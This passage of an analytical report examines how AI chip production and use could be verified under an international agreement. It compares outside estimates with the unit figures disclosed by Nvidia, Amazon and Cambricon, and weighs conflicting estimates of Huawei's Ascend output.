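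The draft's design goal is a system that operators could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the hardware. They think tapping all the traffic between AI chips would mean redesigning or modifying equipment that is proprietary or packaged with the chips. Taps placed further away would be easier to install but would capture less.

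The chips could also record their own work through built-in security features, but Baker and colleagues write that the features in current chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government. Replacing 4 million H100-class chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The table shows what these checks, and others that rely on people, could contribute to a chip count or replace in it.

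| Check | Contribution to the count | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Show how many chip-hours each provider supplied, but omit chips that companies run for themselves | Usable now, according to Ansari |
| Power and other physical sensors | Test whether declared work explains what the declared chips were doing | Ansari considers power meters usable now for coarse detection; Baker and colleagues see unsolved problems in more exact accounting |
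| Network taps | Replace a total with a record of the work on each declared cluster | The strongest versions need new hardware, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Meters inside chips | Count operations instead of chips | No working prototype; Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread widely |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could expose false figures and undeclared sites | Ready to set up, but of unclear effectiveness, according to Baker and colleagues |
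| Staff interviews | Could expose inconsistencies in declared figures | Simple and with precedents, but of unclear effectiveness, according to Baker and colleagues |
| National intelligence | Could locate undeclared sites without the host's co-operation | Already in use for other treaties, but of unclear effectiveness, according to Baker and colleagues |

Checking how chips are used is a poor substitute for counting them when the main problem is limited access. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves a data centre and of the devices they touch, along with random inspections of the equipment. A government that limits inspectors to a few factory visits is unlikely to agree to these measures in every large data centre.

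### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Checks that rely on people need less new technology. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes in which employees could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifier's staff regularly in person. The programmes could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. In the earlier example, a foundry sent 360,000 dies to a declared packaging plant and 60,000 to an undeclared one. A shipping clerk who saw a declaration of 360,000 could report that it was wrong, even if the two plants had agreed on their records.

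Hiding production would probably involve many people. A specialist with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change has to pass several rounds of approval. AI developers also have large staffs. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could restrict the secret to a small group and watch its members closely, and automation may reduce the number of people needed.

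Interviews can reveal discrepancies even when employees don't intend to disclose anything. If a packaging manager describes three shifts a day and the declared output would need only one, the verifier has a reason to look further. Negotiators could limit questions to agreed subjects to protect trade secrets. Well-prepared staff may still lie convincingly, and Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

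Intelligence agencies can work without the host's consent, and their tips have been valuable in nuclear cases, but those cases also show the risk of relying on the agencies alone. According to Baker, some experts think the original nuclear safeguards omitted secret sites partly because negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find them, but in Iraq the agencies did not reliably do so. Agencies may also delay sharing what they know, as when they told the IAEA about Syria's secret reactor only after Israel had bombed it.

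Intelligence agencies can be slow or unsure as well. The United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after Russia began work on a banned missile, though Baker tentatively judges that this was soon enough. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons had no verification system of its own, and US intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russia's compliance once an older treaty's inspections had ended. Intelligence can also produce false alarms, such as the mistaken belief before the 2003 war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

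A tip is most useful when inspectors can follow it up. An intelligence report may give the location of an undeclared packaging plant but not its output, and other governments may suspect that the accuser invented the claim. Inspectors can visit the site, count what is there and compare the count with supply records. Other governments are more likely to accept their findings than a secret claim.

### Why use checks still need a count

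Defenders of chip counting can reply that use checks have the same blind spot, since a network tap collects no evidence from a data centre where nobody has installed one. Baker and colleagues therefore require verifiers to check that declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and to rule out large groups of undeclared chips. One of their main ways to rule out undeclared chips is to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, which is difficult without knowing how many the factory made.

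The weaker of these checks largely determines how well the system works, because a violator can choose where to cheat. Suppose taps would catch 95 percent of forbidden training runs in declared data centres, but verifiers have only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A sensible violator would use the hidden one and face a 30 percent risk of being caught. Raising the taps' success rate to 99 percent would not change that risk, but better production records might increase it, since missing chips would give inspectors a reason to search.

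A violator could also combine small violations. If an agreement forbids undeclared use of 5,000 chips or more, a developer might take 3,000 from a declared data centre and 3,000 from a hidden stock, exceeding the limit only when the two are added together. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each check, perhaps half the overall one. The chip count then has to be more accurate than the overall limit alone would require.

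A hidden stock of chips would be useless to a violator if each chip had a built-in lock that blocked forbidden work. But verifiers would still have to make sure that every factory installs the lock, and they would have to find older chips that lack it.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could in principle expose hidden chips without a production count, but their reliability is uncertain, so an agreement that depended on them would be risky. Some agreements also do not need a complete count. A developer can prove that it trained a particular model on approved data by opening only the chips it used to inspectors, though it would have to account for the remaining chips to prove that it trained no other model.

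## How accurate outside estimates are when companies publish figures

Chip designers seldom publish unit counts, so errors in outside estimates can go unnoticed for years. But since late 2025, three companies have given figures for chips that Epoch AI tracks. Nvidia's chief executive gave totals for two generations of chips, Amazon gave a total for Trainium2, and Cambricon published its production and sales.

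The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with the first two companies' figures and gives each error as a percentage of the company's figure. It omits Cambricon because Epoch AI based that estimate on the company's own annual report, so comparing the two would not be an independent test.

| Chips | Method | Estimate | Company's figure | Error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, excluding China | Revenue divided by price | 4.3 million | 4 million | +7.5% | Rounding by Nvidia, or revenue that belonged to other products |
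| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025, excluding China | Revenue divided by price | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% | Too little revenue assigned to Blackwell, or prices set too high |
| Amazon Trainium2, first estimate | Chips at two sites, scaled up | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% | The two sites held more of the total than the estimate implied |
| Amazon Trainium2, later model | The same, with a range for each input | 1.9 million (1.3–2.7 million) | 1.4 million | +36% | Probably too many chips assigned to the larger site |

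### Six million dies, three million chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, presented the Nvidia figures at a conference in Washington in October 2025. His slide listed shipments of 4 million Hopper processors and 6 million Blackwell processors. According to small print on the slide, each Blackwell chip counted as two because it contains two processor dies, so Epoch AI halves the 6 million to get 3 million chips. The 4 million needs no conversion because each Hopper chip has one processor die.

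Readers of the press coverage could easily miss that the 6 million figure counts dies, of which each Blackwell chip has two. The market research firm TrendForce repeated the figure as "units" in *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025). It also compared 20 million expected units of the new generation with 4 million Hoppers, which looks like a fivefold increase. If the 20 million are dies too, the increase in chips is two and a half times. Anyone who took the 6 million for chips would conclude that Epoch AI had missed 58 percent of Blackwell shipments.

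A verifier could have caught the mistake from Nvidia's accounts without seeing the slide. Nvidia's Compute revenue from February to October 2025 was $111 billion, and Blackwell had brought in $11 billion in the quarter before. Even if all $122 billion came from Blackwell, 6 million chips would have sold for only about $20,000 each, while Huang had put the price at $30,000 to $40,000. In this case, an outside estimate was accurate enough to show that the obvious reading of the company's figure was wrong.

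An earlier Nvidia slide caused similar confusion. In March 2025, Manufacturing Dive (2025) reported that Nvidia had already sold more than 3.6 million Blackwell processors that year to the four largest US cloud companies, nearly three times the number of Hoppers sold in 2024. At Epoch AI's prices, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January would pay for only about 300,000 chips, so the 3.6 million were almost certainly orders rather than deliveries. If the figure also counted dies rather than chips, the number of chips was less than 50% higher than the number of Hoppers sold in 2024.

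### Why the Blackwell estimate was low

Rounding alone could explain the Hopper error, since 4.3 million also rounds to 4 million. Epoch AI doubts that it explains the Blackwell error. The 2.54 million Blackwell chips contain 5.1 million dies, and the head of a listed company is more likely to round that down to 5 million than up to 6 million.

Epoch AI may have set its Blackwell prices too high, but price alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 2.54 million and 3 million chips. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, 2.54 million chips would have earned about $100 billion, or $39,400 each. For 3 million chips to earn the same amount, the average price would have to be about $33,400. That is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the first Blackwell systems and below its range for the newer B300 systems. Nvidia sells cheaper versions, but Epoch AI thinks the expensive rack systems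 are by far the most popular.

The other possibility is that Epoch AI credited Hopper with some of Blackwell's revenue. It estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, while Huang gave $100 billion. Moving $18 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would raise the Blackwell estimate to 3 million and leave Hopper with $108 billion. At Epoch AI's prices, $108 billion equals about 3.7 million Hoppers, which still rounds to 4 million. This explanation fits all of Huang's figures fairly well, but Nvidia's executives were quite specific about how revenue divided between the generations, which counts against it. Epoch AI has left the question open.

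The two errors nearly cancel out. Epoch AI's combined total for the two generations is 6.84 million chips, 2 percent below Nvidia's 7 million. That would be reassuring if the limit were on the number of chips, but less so if it were on computing power, because a Blackwell chip has more computing power than a Hopper.

### Prices adjusted to fit the answer

The Hopper estimate was not a fair test because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to match Huang's unit count.

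Epoch AI found broad agreement among other reports that Hoppers cost in the low to mid $20,000s by 2024 and 2025. If it had used $25,000 throughout, its $126 billion revenue figure would have implied about 5 million chips, 25 percent too many. That probably overstates the error, because prices seem to have been higher during the 2023 shortage. The error without Huang's help was therefore probably between 7.5 and 25 percent.

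Epoch AI was right to use the disclosure, since it wanted the best available estimate. But when Epoch AI describes its Nvidia estimates as corroborated by the company's disclosures, the two agree partly because Epoch AI used a disclosure to make the estimates. Blackwell is a better test, because Epoch AI reports no similar adjustment to its Blackwell prices. The tests for the two chip generations are still not independent, because any revenue wrongly assigned to one generation is missing from the other.

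### Amazon's 1.4 million

Trainium2 is the cleanest test of the three. Epoch AI published its estimate of 2.5 million chips in early January 2026. On 5 February, Amazon (2026) announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure the following month.

Amazon does not publish quarterly Trainium2 revenue, so Epoch AI had estimated Amazon's total number of chips by scaling up from those in two data centres that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic under Project Rainier. The later model does this by assuming that the two sites held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's chips, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. The middle values of these ranges put 58 percent of all Trainium2 chips at the two sites.

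Epoch AI estimates that the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 714,000 chips and the one in Madison, Mississippi, had 320,000. If the two sites held 58 percent of all the chips, the total would be about 1.8 million, close to the model's median of 1.9 million. For Amazon's total to be right, they would have to hold 74 percent, which is near the top of the model's range.

Epoch AI may also have put too many chips at New Carlisle. Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and in February it still said 500,000+. Epoch AI notes that Amazon often uses the name Project Rainier for New Carlisle alone. If New Carlisle has 500,000 chips and Madison has 320,000, the same 58 percent gives a total of 1.4 million, which is what Amazon reported. The match could be a coincidence, and Amazon may have been repeating an old number in February.

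Epoch AI set the upper end of its range for New Carlisle at 1 million Trainium2 chips to allow for Amazon's plans. According to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that Anthropic expected to reach that number by the end of 2025. Such plans are weak evidence of what a company has installed, because construction and deliveries often run late.

Morgan Stanley's packaging-based forecast did better. In February 2025, the bank expected TSMC to make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which would mean 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of 1.375 million, 2 percent below Amazon's figure. The close match was probably partly luck, since the bank made its forecast early in the year using packaging allocations, which come before delivery.

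### What "landed" means

Amazon did not define "landed", which could mean delivered to a data centre or already running there. In the same sentence, Amazon described Trainium2 as fully subscribed (customers had taken all of it), which Epoch AI thinks suggests the chips were in operation. Amazon said on the earnings call that the total was "over" 1.4 million. The count also seems to be from early February rather than the end of December.

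These uncertainties partly offset each other, and Epoch AI suggests they could amount to about 10 percent. The true total would then be between 1.26 and 1.54 million, and the first estimate would still be 62 to 98 percent too high.

A count of chips received leaves out those still in transit, which is a problem for a verifier who wants to know how many chips the factories made. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025, or 108,000 a month. At that rate, each month that chips spend between the packaging plant and the data centre leaves another 108,000 out of the count, or about 8 percent of the total.

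### Amazon's later figures

In April, Amazon (2026) reported that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, and that more than half were Trainium. These figures are not a direct test of the Trainium2 estimate, because Amazon had begun shipping the next model, Trainium3, at the start of the year.

Amazon's total of 2.1 million AI chips, which includes Nvidia's, does support the lower Trainium2 total, though. Epoch AI's revised timeline implies about 890,000 Trainium2 deliveries in the last nine months of 2025. Another 160,000 Trainium chips of either generation in early 2026, which is easily plausible, would bring Trainium to half of Amazon's total. If the original Trainium2 total of 2.5 million had been right, the same timeline would imply 1.6 million deliveries in those nine months. That number would reach about 2.2 million by the end of March even if deliveries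 had stopped growing, so Trainium alone would have exceeded Amazon's total for all AI chips. The two Amazon figures are consistent, but Amazon supplied both.

In July, Amazon (2026) announced that its chip business had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue, but did not include the number of AI chips among its highlights. That business includes ordinary processors as well as Trainium, so the revenue can't be converted into a number of AI chips.

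On 29 October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to a Chinese report on the earnings call (Bao Yilong, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). At that rate, Amazon would install 2.25 million a year, only 7 percent more than the April figure. Yet its capital spending that quarter was $75.9 billion, nearly twice what it had spent on property and equipment in the last quarter of 2025. Newer chips may cost more, and companies pay for buildings and equipment well before they install chips. Amazon may also count "installed" chips differently from "landed" ones.

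### Cambricon sold more than it made

Cambricon's annual report for 2025 gives both numbers that a verifier would want, 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold. It also states that production had grown by 409.84 percent and sales by 201.57 percent. Epoch AI uses these rates to work out the totals for 2024:

produced in 2024 = 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 = about 25,000

sold in 2024 = 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 = about 38,900

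Cambricon must therefore have sold about 13,900 units from stock in 2024. These counts cover every product, but Epoch AI wants to count only the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main data-centre AI chip. Epoch AI assumes that all the units made in 2024 were 590s and that Cambricon sold as many 590s as it made that year. It treats the other 13,900 units sold as small edge chips, which go into devices outside data centres.

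This is a strong assumption. It holds only if Cambricon made no edge chips in 2024 and finished the year with as many 590s in stock as it started with. A company about to make five times as many chips might well have been building up its stock.

Epoch AI has supporting evidence. Independent estimates put 2024 shipments of Cambricon's 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. Other reporting put purchases by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at about 20,000, or 80 percent of Epoch AI's total. That is close to the 79.1 percent of revenue that Cambricon received from its largest customer, widely believed to be ByteDance.

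The prices fit less well. Epoch AI's count implies that the average 590 sold for 46,560 yuan in 2024 and 58,760 in 2025, a rise of 26 percent. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance received a steep discount in 2024, but ByteDance's share of the chips almost equaled its share of the revenue, and a steep discount should have made its share of the chips much larger. If the 2024 price had been the same as the 2025 price, Cambricon would have sold about 19,800 of the 590s in 2024, a fifth fewer than Epoch AI estimates. Some price rise is still plausible, because the US ban on Nvidia's H20 left Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives in 2025.

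The 2025 estimate is more secure. Epoch AI divides Cambricon's edge revenue by an assumed price of 471 yuan per chip, which gives 7,204 edge chips and leaves 110,232 of the 590s. If edge chips cost half as much, or if Cambricon sold none, the number of 590s would change by 6.5 percent either way.

Cambricon's figures also show how much production and sales can differ. Across all its products, production was 36 percent below sales in 2024 and 9 percent above sales in 2025. A verifier who used sales to check a production limit would have overestimated production in 2024 and underestimated it in 2025.

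### Whether the intervals held

With Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.5, a 90 percent interval around 2.5 million Trainium2 chips would start at 1.67 million, well above the 1.4 million Amazon announced. The range of 2 to 3 million that You and colleagues gave was also too high. Epoch AI's later model, published after Amazon's announcement, has an interval that includes 1.4 million, but only near the bottom.

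For Nvidia, Epoch AI compared single estimates without intervals. Its quarterly Hopper estimate for late 2024 had bounds within a factor of 1.2. If the same factor applied to the totals, Nvidia's figure of 4 million Hoppers would fall well inside the interval, and its figure of 3 million Blackwells would fall just below the upper bound of 3.05 million.

Three tests are too few to judge the intervals. Even if the intervals were perfectly calibrated, three independent tests would produce at least one miss 27 percent of the time. More encouragingly, Epoch AI knew where it was likely to be wrong, since it had the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in its Trainium estimates. It also treated its count of Trainium chips in large data centres, roughly 1 million, as a reliable minimum, and Amazon's total was indeed higher. The mistake came from guessing how many chips were elsewhere.

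An outside estimate can therefore be accurate to within about 15 percent when a company publishes its revenue and several sources report its prices, though the Hopper case suggests the error can reach 25 percent. When analysts have to guess what share of the chips they have found, they can be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

### Who checked the company's figure

All these errors measure how far an estimate is from a company's claim, which may itself be wrong. Nobody outside Nvidia is known to have counted the Blackwell chips it shipped, and if the true number were 2.8 million, Epoch AI's error would be 9 percent instead of 15.

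Huang gave his totals in a keynote speech, and Amazon listed its Trainium2 count among the business highlights in a release whose financial statements were still unaudited. Auditors later examine the annual accounts, but their opinion does not normally cover a unit count in such a list. It usually does not cover production figures in an annual report like Cambricon's either, because those appear in the management's discussion rather than in the financial statements.

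The risk of lawsuits makes it unlikely that these executives invented their figures, but they had a strong incentive to make their businesses look large. A producer under a treaty limit would have the opposite incentive, so the executives' honesty with investors is weak evidence of how honest a declaration to inspectors would be. Inspectors could at least avoid the confusion over dies and "landed" chips by requiring every declaration to state the unit, the closing date and the stage of production at which the company counted.

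## How far estimates of Huawei's output diverge

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, is much harder to check than Nvidia or Amazon. It publishes no unit counts, and because it is not listed on any stock exchange, it has to disclose little to the public. No foreign auditor has published a count either. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 1 million chips.

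The dispute hardly affects estimates of the world's computing power. According to The Wire China, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 800,000 of Huawei's better chips would provide only 5.3 percent of the processing power that Nvidia produced in 2025. But if the estimates differed by a factor of five, a verifier could not tell whether a declaration from China was accurate.

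Most of the Ascends in these estimates are either 910Bs, which have one processor die, or newer 910Cs, which have two. Some of the dies come from SMIC, China's largest foundry. Others come from a stock made by TSMC, which Huawei obtained through another company in violation of US export controls.

### Estimates for 2024 to 2026

The lowest figures for 2025 came from US officials. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) describes this category as including smartphone chips as well as AI chips. A week later, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Nvidia gave the highest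 figure, in a report to the US government that The Wire China reviewed.

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gives the most detailed estimate. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026) and *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, October 2026) report later shipment counts from the market research firm IDC. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* relays a Wall Street Journal report on 2026 as a whole, based on unnamed sources. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a figure that reportedly influenced the White House. Epoch AI collected most of the remaining estimates but did not date them.

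| Year | Estimator | Chips | Date of estimate | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Financial Times | 200,000 | Not given | 910B |
| 2024 | 36kr | About 400,000 | Not given | 910B |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 450,000 | Not given | 910B |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | September 2025 | All Ascends shipped |
| 2024 | Nvidia | 200,000–450,000 | 2025 | AI chips sold |
| 2025 | Lutnick | About 200,000 | June 2025 | China's capacity for all advanced chips |
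| 2025 | Kessler | 200,000 | June 2025 | Huawei's capacity for Ascends |
| 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Over 800,000 | By June 2025 | Planned deliveries, 910B and 910C |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | About 300,000 | Not given | 910C |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 700,000 | Not given | 910B and 910C, half each |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | September 2025 | All Ascends, including TSMC dies |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 1 million | 2025 | AI chips sold |
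| 2025 | IDC | 812,000 | By April 2026 | AI chips shipped in China |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | About 800,000 | 2026 | 910B and 910C, from other estimates |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | September 2025 | 910Cs possible with Chinese memory alone |
| 2026 | White House, via Bloomberg | "A few million" | December 2025 | Capacity for the 910C |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal | About 1.5 million | July 2026 | Expected shipments of all AI chips |
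| 2026, first half | IDC | 572,000 | October 2026 | AI chips shipped in China |

Some of these estimates are closer than they look. Bloomberg's estimate of 300,000 for 2025 covers only the 910C, and Bernstein's estimate for that chip is 350,000. Nvidia's range for 2024 adds little evidence, because its report cites outside analysts and contains no new modelling. The ends of the range match the Financial Times and Bernstein figures.

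Comparing only chip counts understates the gap between other estimates. Patel and colleagues estimate 15 percent more chips than Bernstein for 2025, and they think far more of them were 910Cs. Their mix needs 39 percent more dies. It would also provide about 46 percent more computing power at the speeds that Epoch AI says are most often quoted for the two models.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Kessler and Patel and colleagues could then both be right, if the other 600,000 chips contain foreign parts. But a chip made entirely in China also needs Chinese memory, which Patel and colleagues say the country's main memory maker had barely begun to ship. By their account, the number of entirely Chinese chips made in 2025 would be close to zero. The official figure makes more sense as an estimate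 of chips with SMIC dies and foreign memory, though Bloomberg Law's account of the hearing doesn't mention that the figure was limited to such chips.

The broader version of Lutnick's claim is harder to defend, because 1,000 wafers would be enough to reach his total for the whole country if each yielded 200 working phone processors. UDN's report puts the output of China's advanced plants in 2025 at about 30,000 wafers a month.

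### Dies in the TSMC stockpile

A verifier can test the high estimate for 2025 by asking whether Huawei had enough dies. Patel and colleagues count 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs:

dies needed = 152,000 × 1 + 653,000 × 2 = 1,458,000

According to one report, Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Other accounts give similar numbers but refer to chips instead of dies. The House Select Committee on China refers to nearly 3 million chips that TSMC produced for a Huawei shell company, and Nvidia's report cites a Reuters figure of 2 to 3 million. The difference matters because 2.9 million dies could make 2.9 million 910Bs but only 1.45 million 910Cs, which use two dies each.

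Huawei's 2024 shipments would have needed about 557,000 dies if 50,000 of the 507,000 chips were 910Cs. The stock could therefore have supplied every Ascend in both years with about 885,000 dies left over, before packaging losses. At the 2025 rate, the remainder would last another seven months, until about August 2026. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by June, so their figures are roughly consistent.

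However, the calculation works even if SMIC contributed no dies, so it provides little evidence about China's own capacity. It is also consistent with Nvidia's estimate, because 1 million chips at the same mix of models would need 1.8 million dies, which the stock could have supplied.

Huawei's total output could also have been only 200,000 chips. If all of them were 910Cs, Huawei would have used 400,000 dies in 2025 and kept nearly 2 million in storage while Chinese buyers were short of AI chips. A packaging bottleneck might explain that. Without one, the size of the stock is a reason to doubt that total.

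### What the teardown found

In October 2025, the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had made critical components of the 910C, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the House Select Committee on China. In a teardown, engineers open the package, measure and photograph the parts, and compare them with parts from known factories. Manufacturers build their circuits differently, so a die's structure can be good evidence of who made it. The engineers need a sample of the chip but no help from the company that made it.

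The teardown gives a verifier physical evidence of the foreign supply by connecting TSMC's dies to Huawei's product. The Wire China reports that the Chinese company Sophgo diverted the dies to Huawei, so TSMC's records would show how many it had made, but under the wrong customer. Later rules require foundries to check their customers more closely.

A teardown can't show how many 910Cs exist, or even that all of them contain TSMC dies. The committee goes further, saying the evidence suggests Huawei's flagship was not made in China. But if a quarter of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, engineers who opened ten chosen at random would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding TSMC dies in every one. A research firm also has to take the samples it can get, which may come from an early batch.

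Teardowns could help estimate Huawei's output if someone combined them with other records. Suppose all 2.9 million TSMC dies went into finished Ascends, and a random sample of Ascends showed that half their dies came from TSMC. Huawei would then have used about 5.8 million dies in total. The sample would have to represent every year and model, and the verifier would need to know that no TSMC dies remained in storage.

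### SMIC's capacity and yield

Estimates of China's own capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called this conservative. The Wall Street Journal put the total for all Chinese chipmakers that year at about 30,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a planned fivefold increase to 100,000, which implies a starting point of about 20,000.

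Even the middle figure is more than enough for Ascend production. At 60 dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, and a yield of 50 percent, SMIC would need about 4,000 wafers a month to make 1.46 million dies in a year. At a yield of 20 percent, it would need about 10,000, or a third of China's 30,000. The wafer supply therefore can't rule out any of the 2025 estimates.

The true number depends on SMIC's yield and on how much capacity it gives to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, neither of which outsiders know. Patel and colleagues call the yield poor and say SMIC gave Ascend chips a relatively small share of its capacity because small phone processors were better business. They thought this allocation could change quickly. Other Chinese phone companies can still buy processors from TSMC, so SMIC could make fewer phone chips without leaving the country short of phones.

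Production at SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A wafer started in May 2025 would probably not become a packaged chip until 2026. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, nearly twice the number of Ascends they thought Huawei would ship. They attributed the difference to a lack of memory, but the delay could explain part of it.

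They also predicted that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. Later reports make that doubtful. The House Select Committee on China cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour. UDN reported that Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that the shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity was the main constraint on Chinese AI chips.

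### The memory limit

Patel and colleagues based their forecast for 2026 on high-bandwidth memory. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung before US restrictions took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected China to run out of foreign stacks by the end of 2025, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Without more foreign memory, they wrote, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends that year.

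Their own figures don't account for all the memory. If the 910B uses four stacks, half as many as the 910C, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 8 million stacks. Another 5 million would remain, enough for about 600,000 910Cs. Other Chinese designers may have used much of this. IDC's figures imply that they shipped about 840,000 AI chips in 2025, though some of those may have used other kinds of memory. Some stacks would also have been lost in packaging. The forecast therefore depends on how the companies shared the stockpile, which is much harder to find out than how much Samsung sold.

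More memory could have arrived illegally. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that carried HBM, presumably so buyers could remove the memory. They believe this route has closed but others may exist. Huawei has also announced its own HBM, which Tom's Hardware says it developed with CXMT, but outsiders don't know how quickly CXMT can make it.

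### Who benefits from a high or low figure

The US officials who gave the low figures were defending export controls, and low output from Huawei would be evidence that the controls work. But Kessler also warned Congress against "a false sense of security" and said that China was catching up quickly, which suggests that he wasn't only trying to reassure lawmakers. Six months later, the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Bloomberg reported that officials had considered estimates of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026, a high figure that supported the decision. The high and low figures cover different years, so both could have been given honestly.

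Nvidia had a reason to prefer high estimates because it wanted to sell in China and argued that Huawei's sales would soar if it couldn't. It took its evidence from others, so any bias would probably be in which estimates it chose. Its figure of 1 million for 2025 is higher than any estimate for that year that Epoch AI collected. In a letter questioning the H200 decision, the House Select Committee's chairman stressed Huawei's dependence on foreign parts, which is consistent with the teardown evidence but also suits his argument.

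SemiAnalysis sells its research and openly argues for tighter controls on memory. A high figure for 2025 and a low forecast for 2026 help that argument, because together they suggest that Huawei depends on foreign supplies that the United States can cut off. SemiAnalysis also explains its reasoning in much more detail than the others, so readers can check parts of it. Bernstein and IDC have no obvious reason to favor high or low estimates, since their clients could lose money from an error in either direction.

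Huawei has reasons both to overstate and to understate its output. Customers want to know that it can deliver, but boasting might provoke tighter controls. In June 2025, Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated the company's achievements in AI chips. By October 2026, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, was saying that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei could collect. He gave no number of chips, according to UDN's *華為：AI晶片三年後供需平衡 堅持走NPO路線 推動產業標準*.

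### What later evidence favours

Later evidence favours a 2025 total of about 800,000 chips. IDC's figure of 812,000 is within 1 percent of the figure from Patel and colleagues. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026 would be twice the 2025 total, which implies about 750,000 for 2025.

These figures may not be independent. The Journal reported Huawei's plan to deliver over 800,000 chips before SemiAnalysis or IDC published its total, and either firm could have used that plan as a starting point. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 relies heavily on SemiAnalysis, so it adds little independent evidence.

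Cambricon's published sales provide a limited test of IDC's count. IDC counted about 116,000 Cambricon chips in 2025, 1 percent below Cambricon's own total and 5 percent above Epoch AI's estimate of Cambricon's data-centre chips. But IDC may have got the number from Cambricon, and Huawei publishes no comparable figures.

IDC's figures for Nvidia also raise doubt about which Huawei chips it counted. Baptista and Pan report that IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. But Tom's Hardware reported in May that Nvidia had delivered no H200s there and that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put its market share at zero. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, so the total might include weaker or smuggled chips. If IDC used an equally broad definition for Huawei, its 812,000 could include products other than the 910B and 910C, and its close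 match with SemiAnalysis would be partly coincidence.

Revenue gives another rough check. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei sold only 200,000 chips, the average price would be $37,500, about the price of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. At 805,000 chips, the average would be about $9,300, slightly more than Cambricon received for its main AI chip. This makes 200,000 look much too low for total sales. Revenue is weaker evidence for 800,000, because an average price of $15,000 would imply only 500,000 chips.

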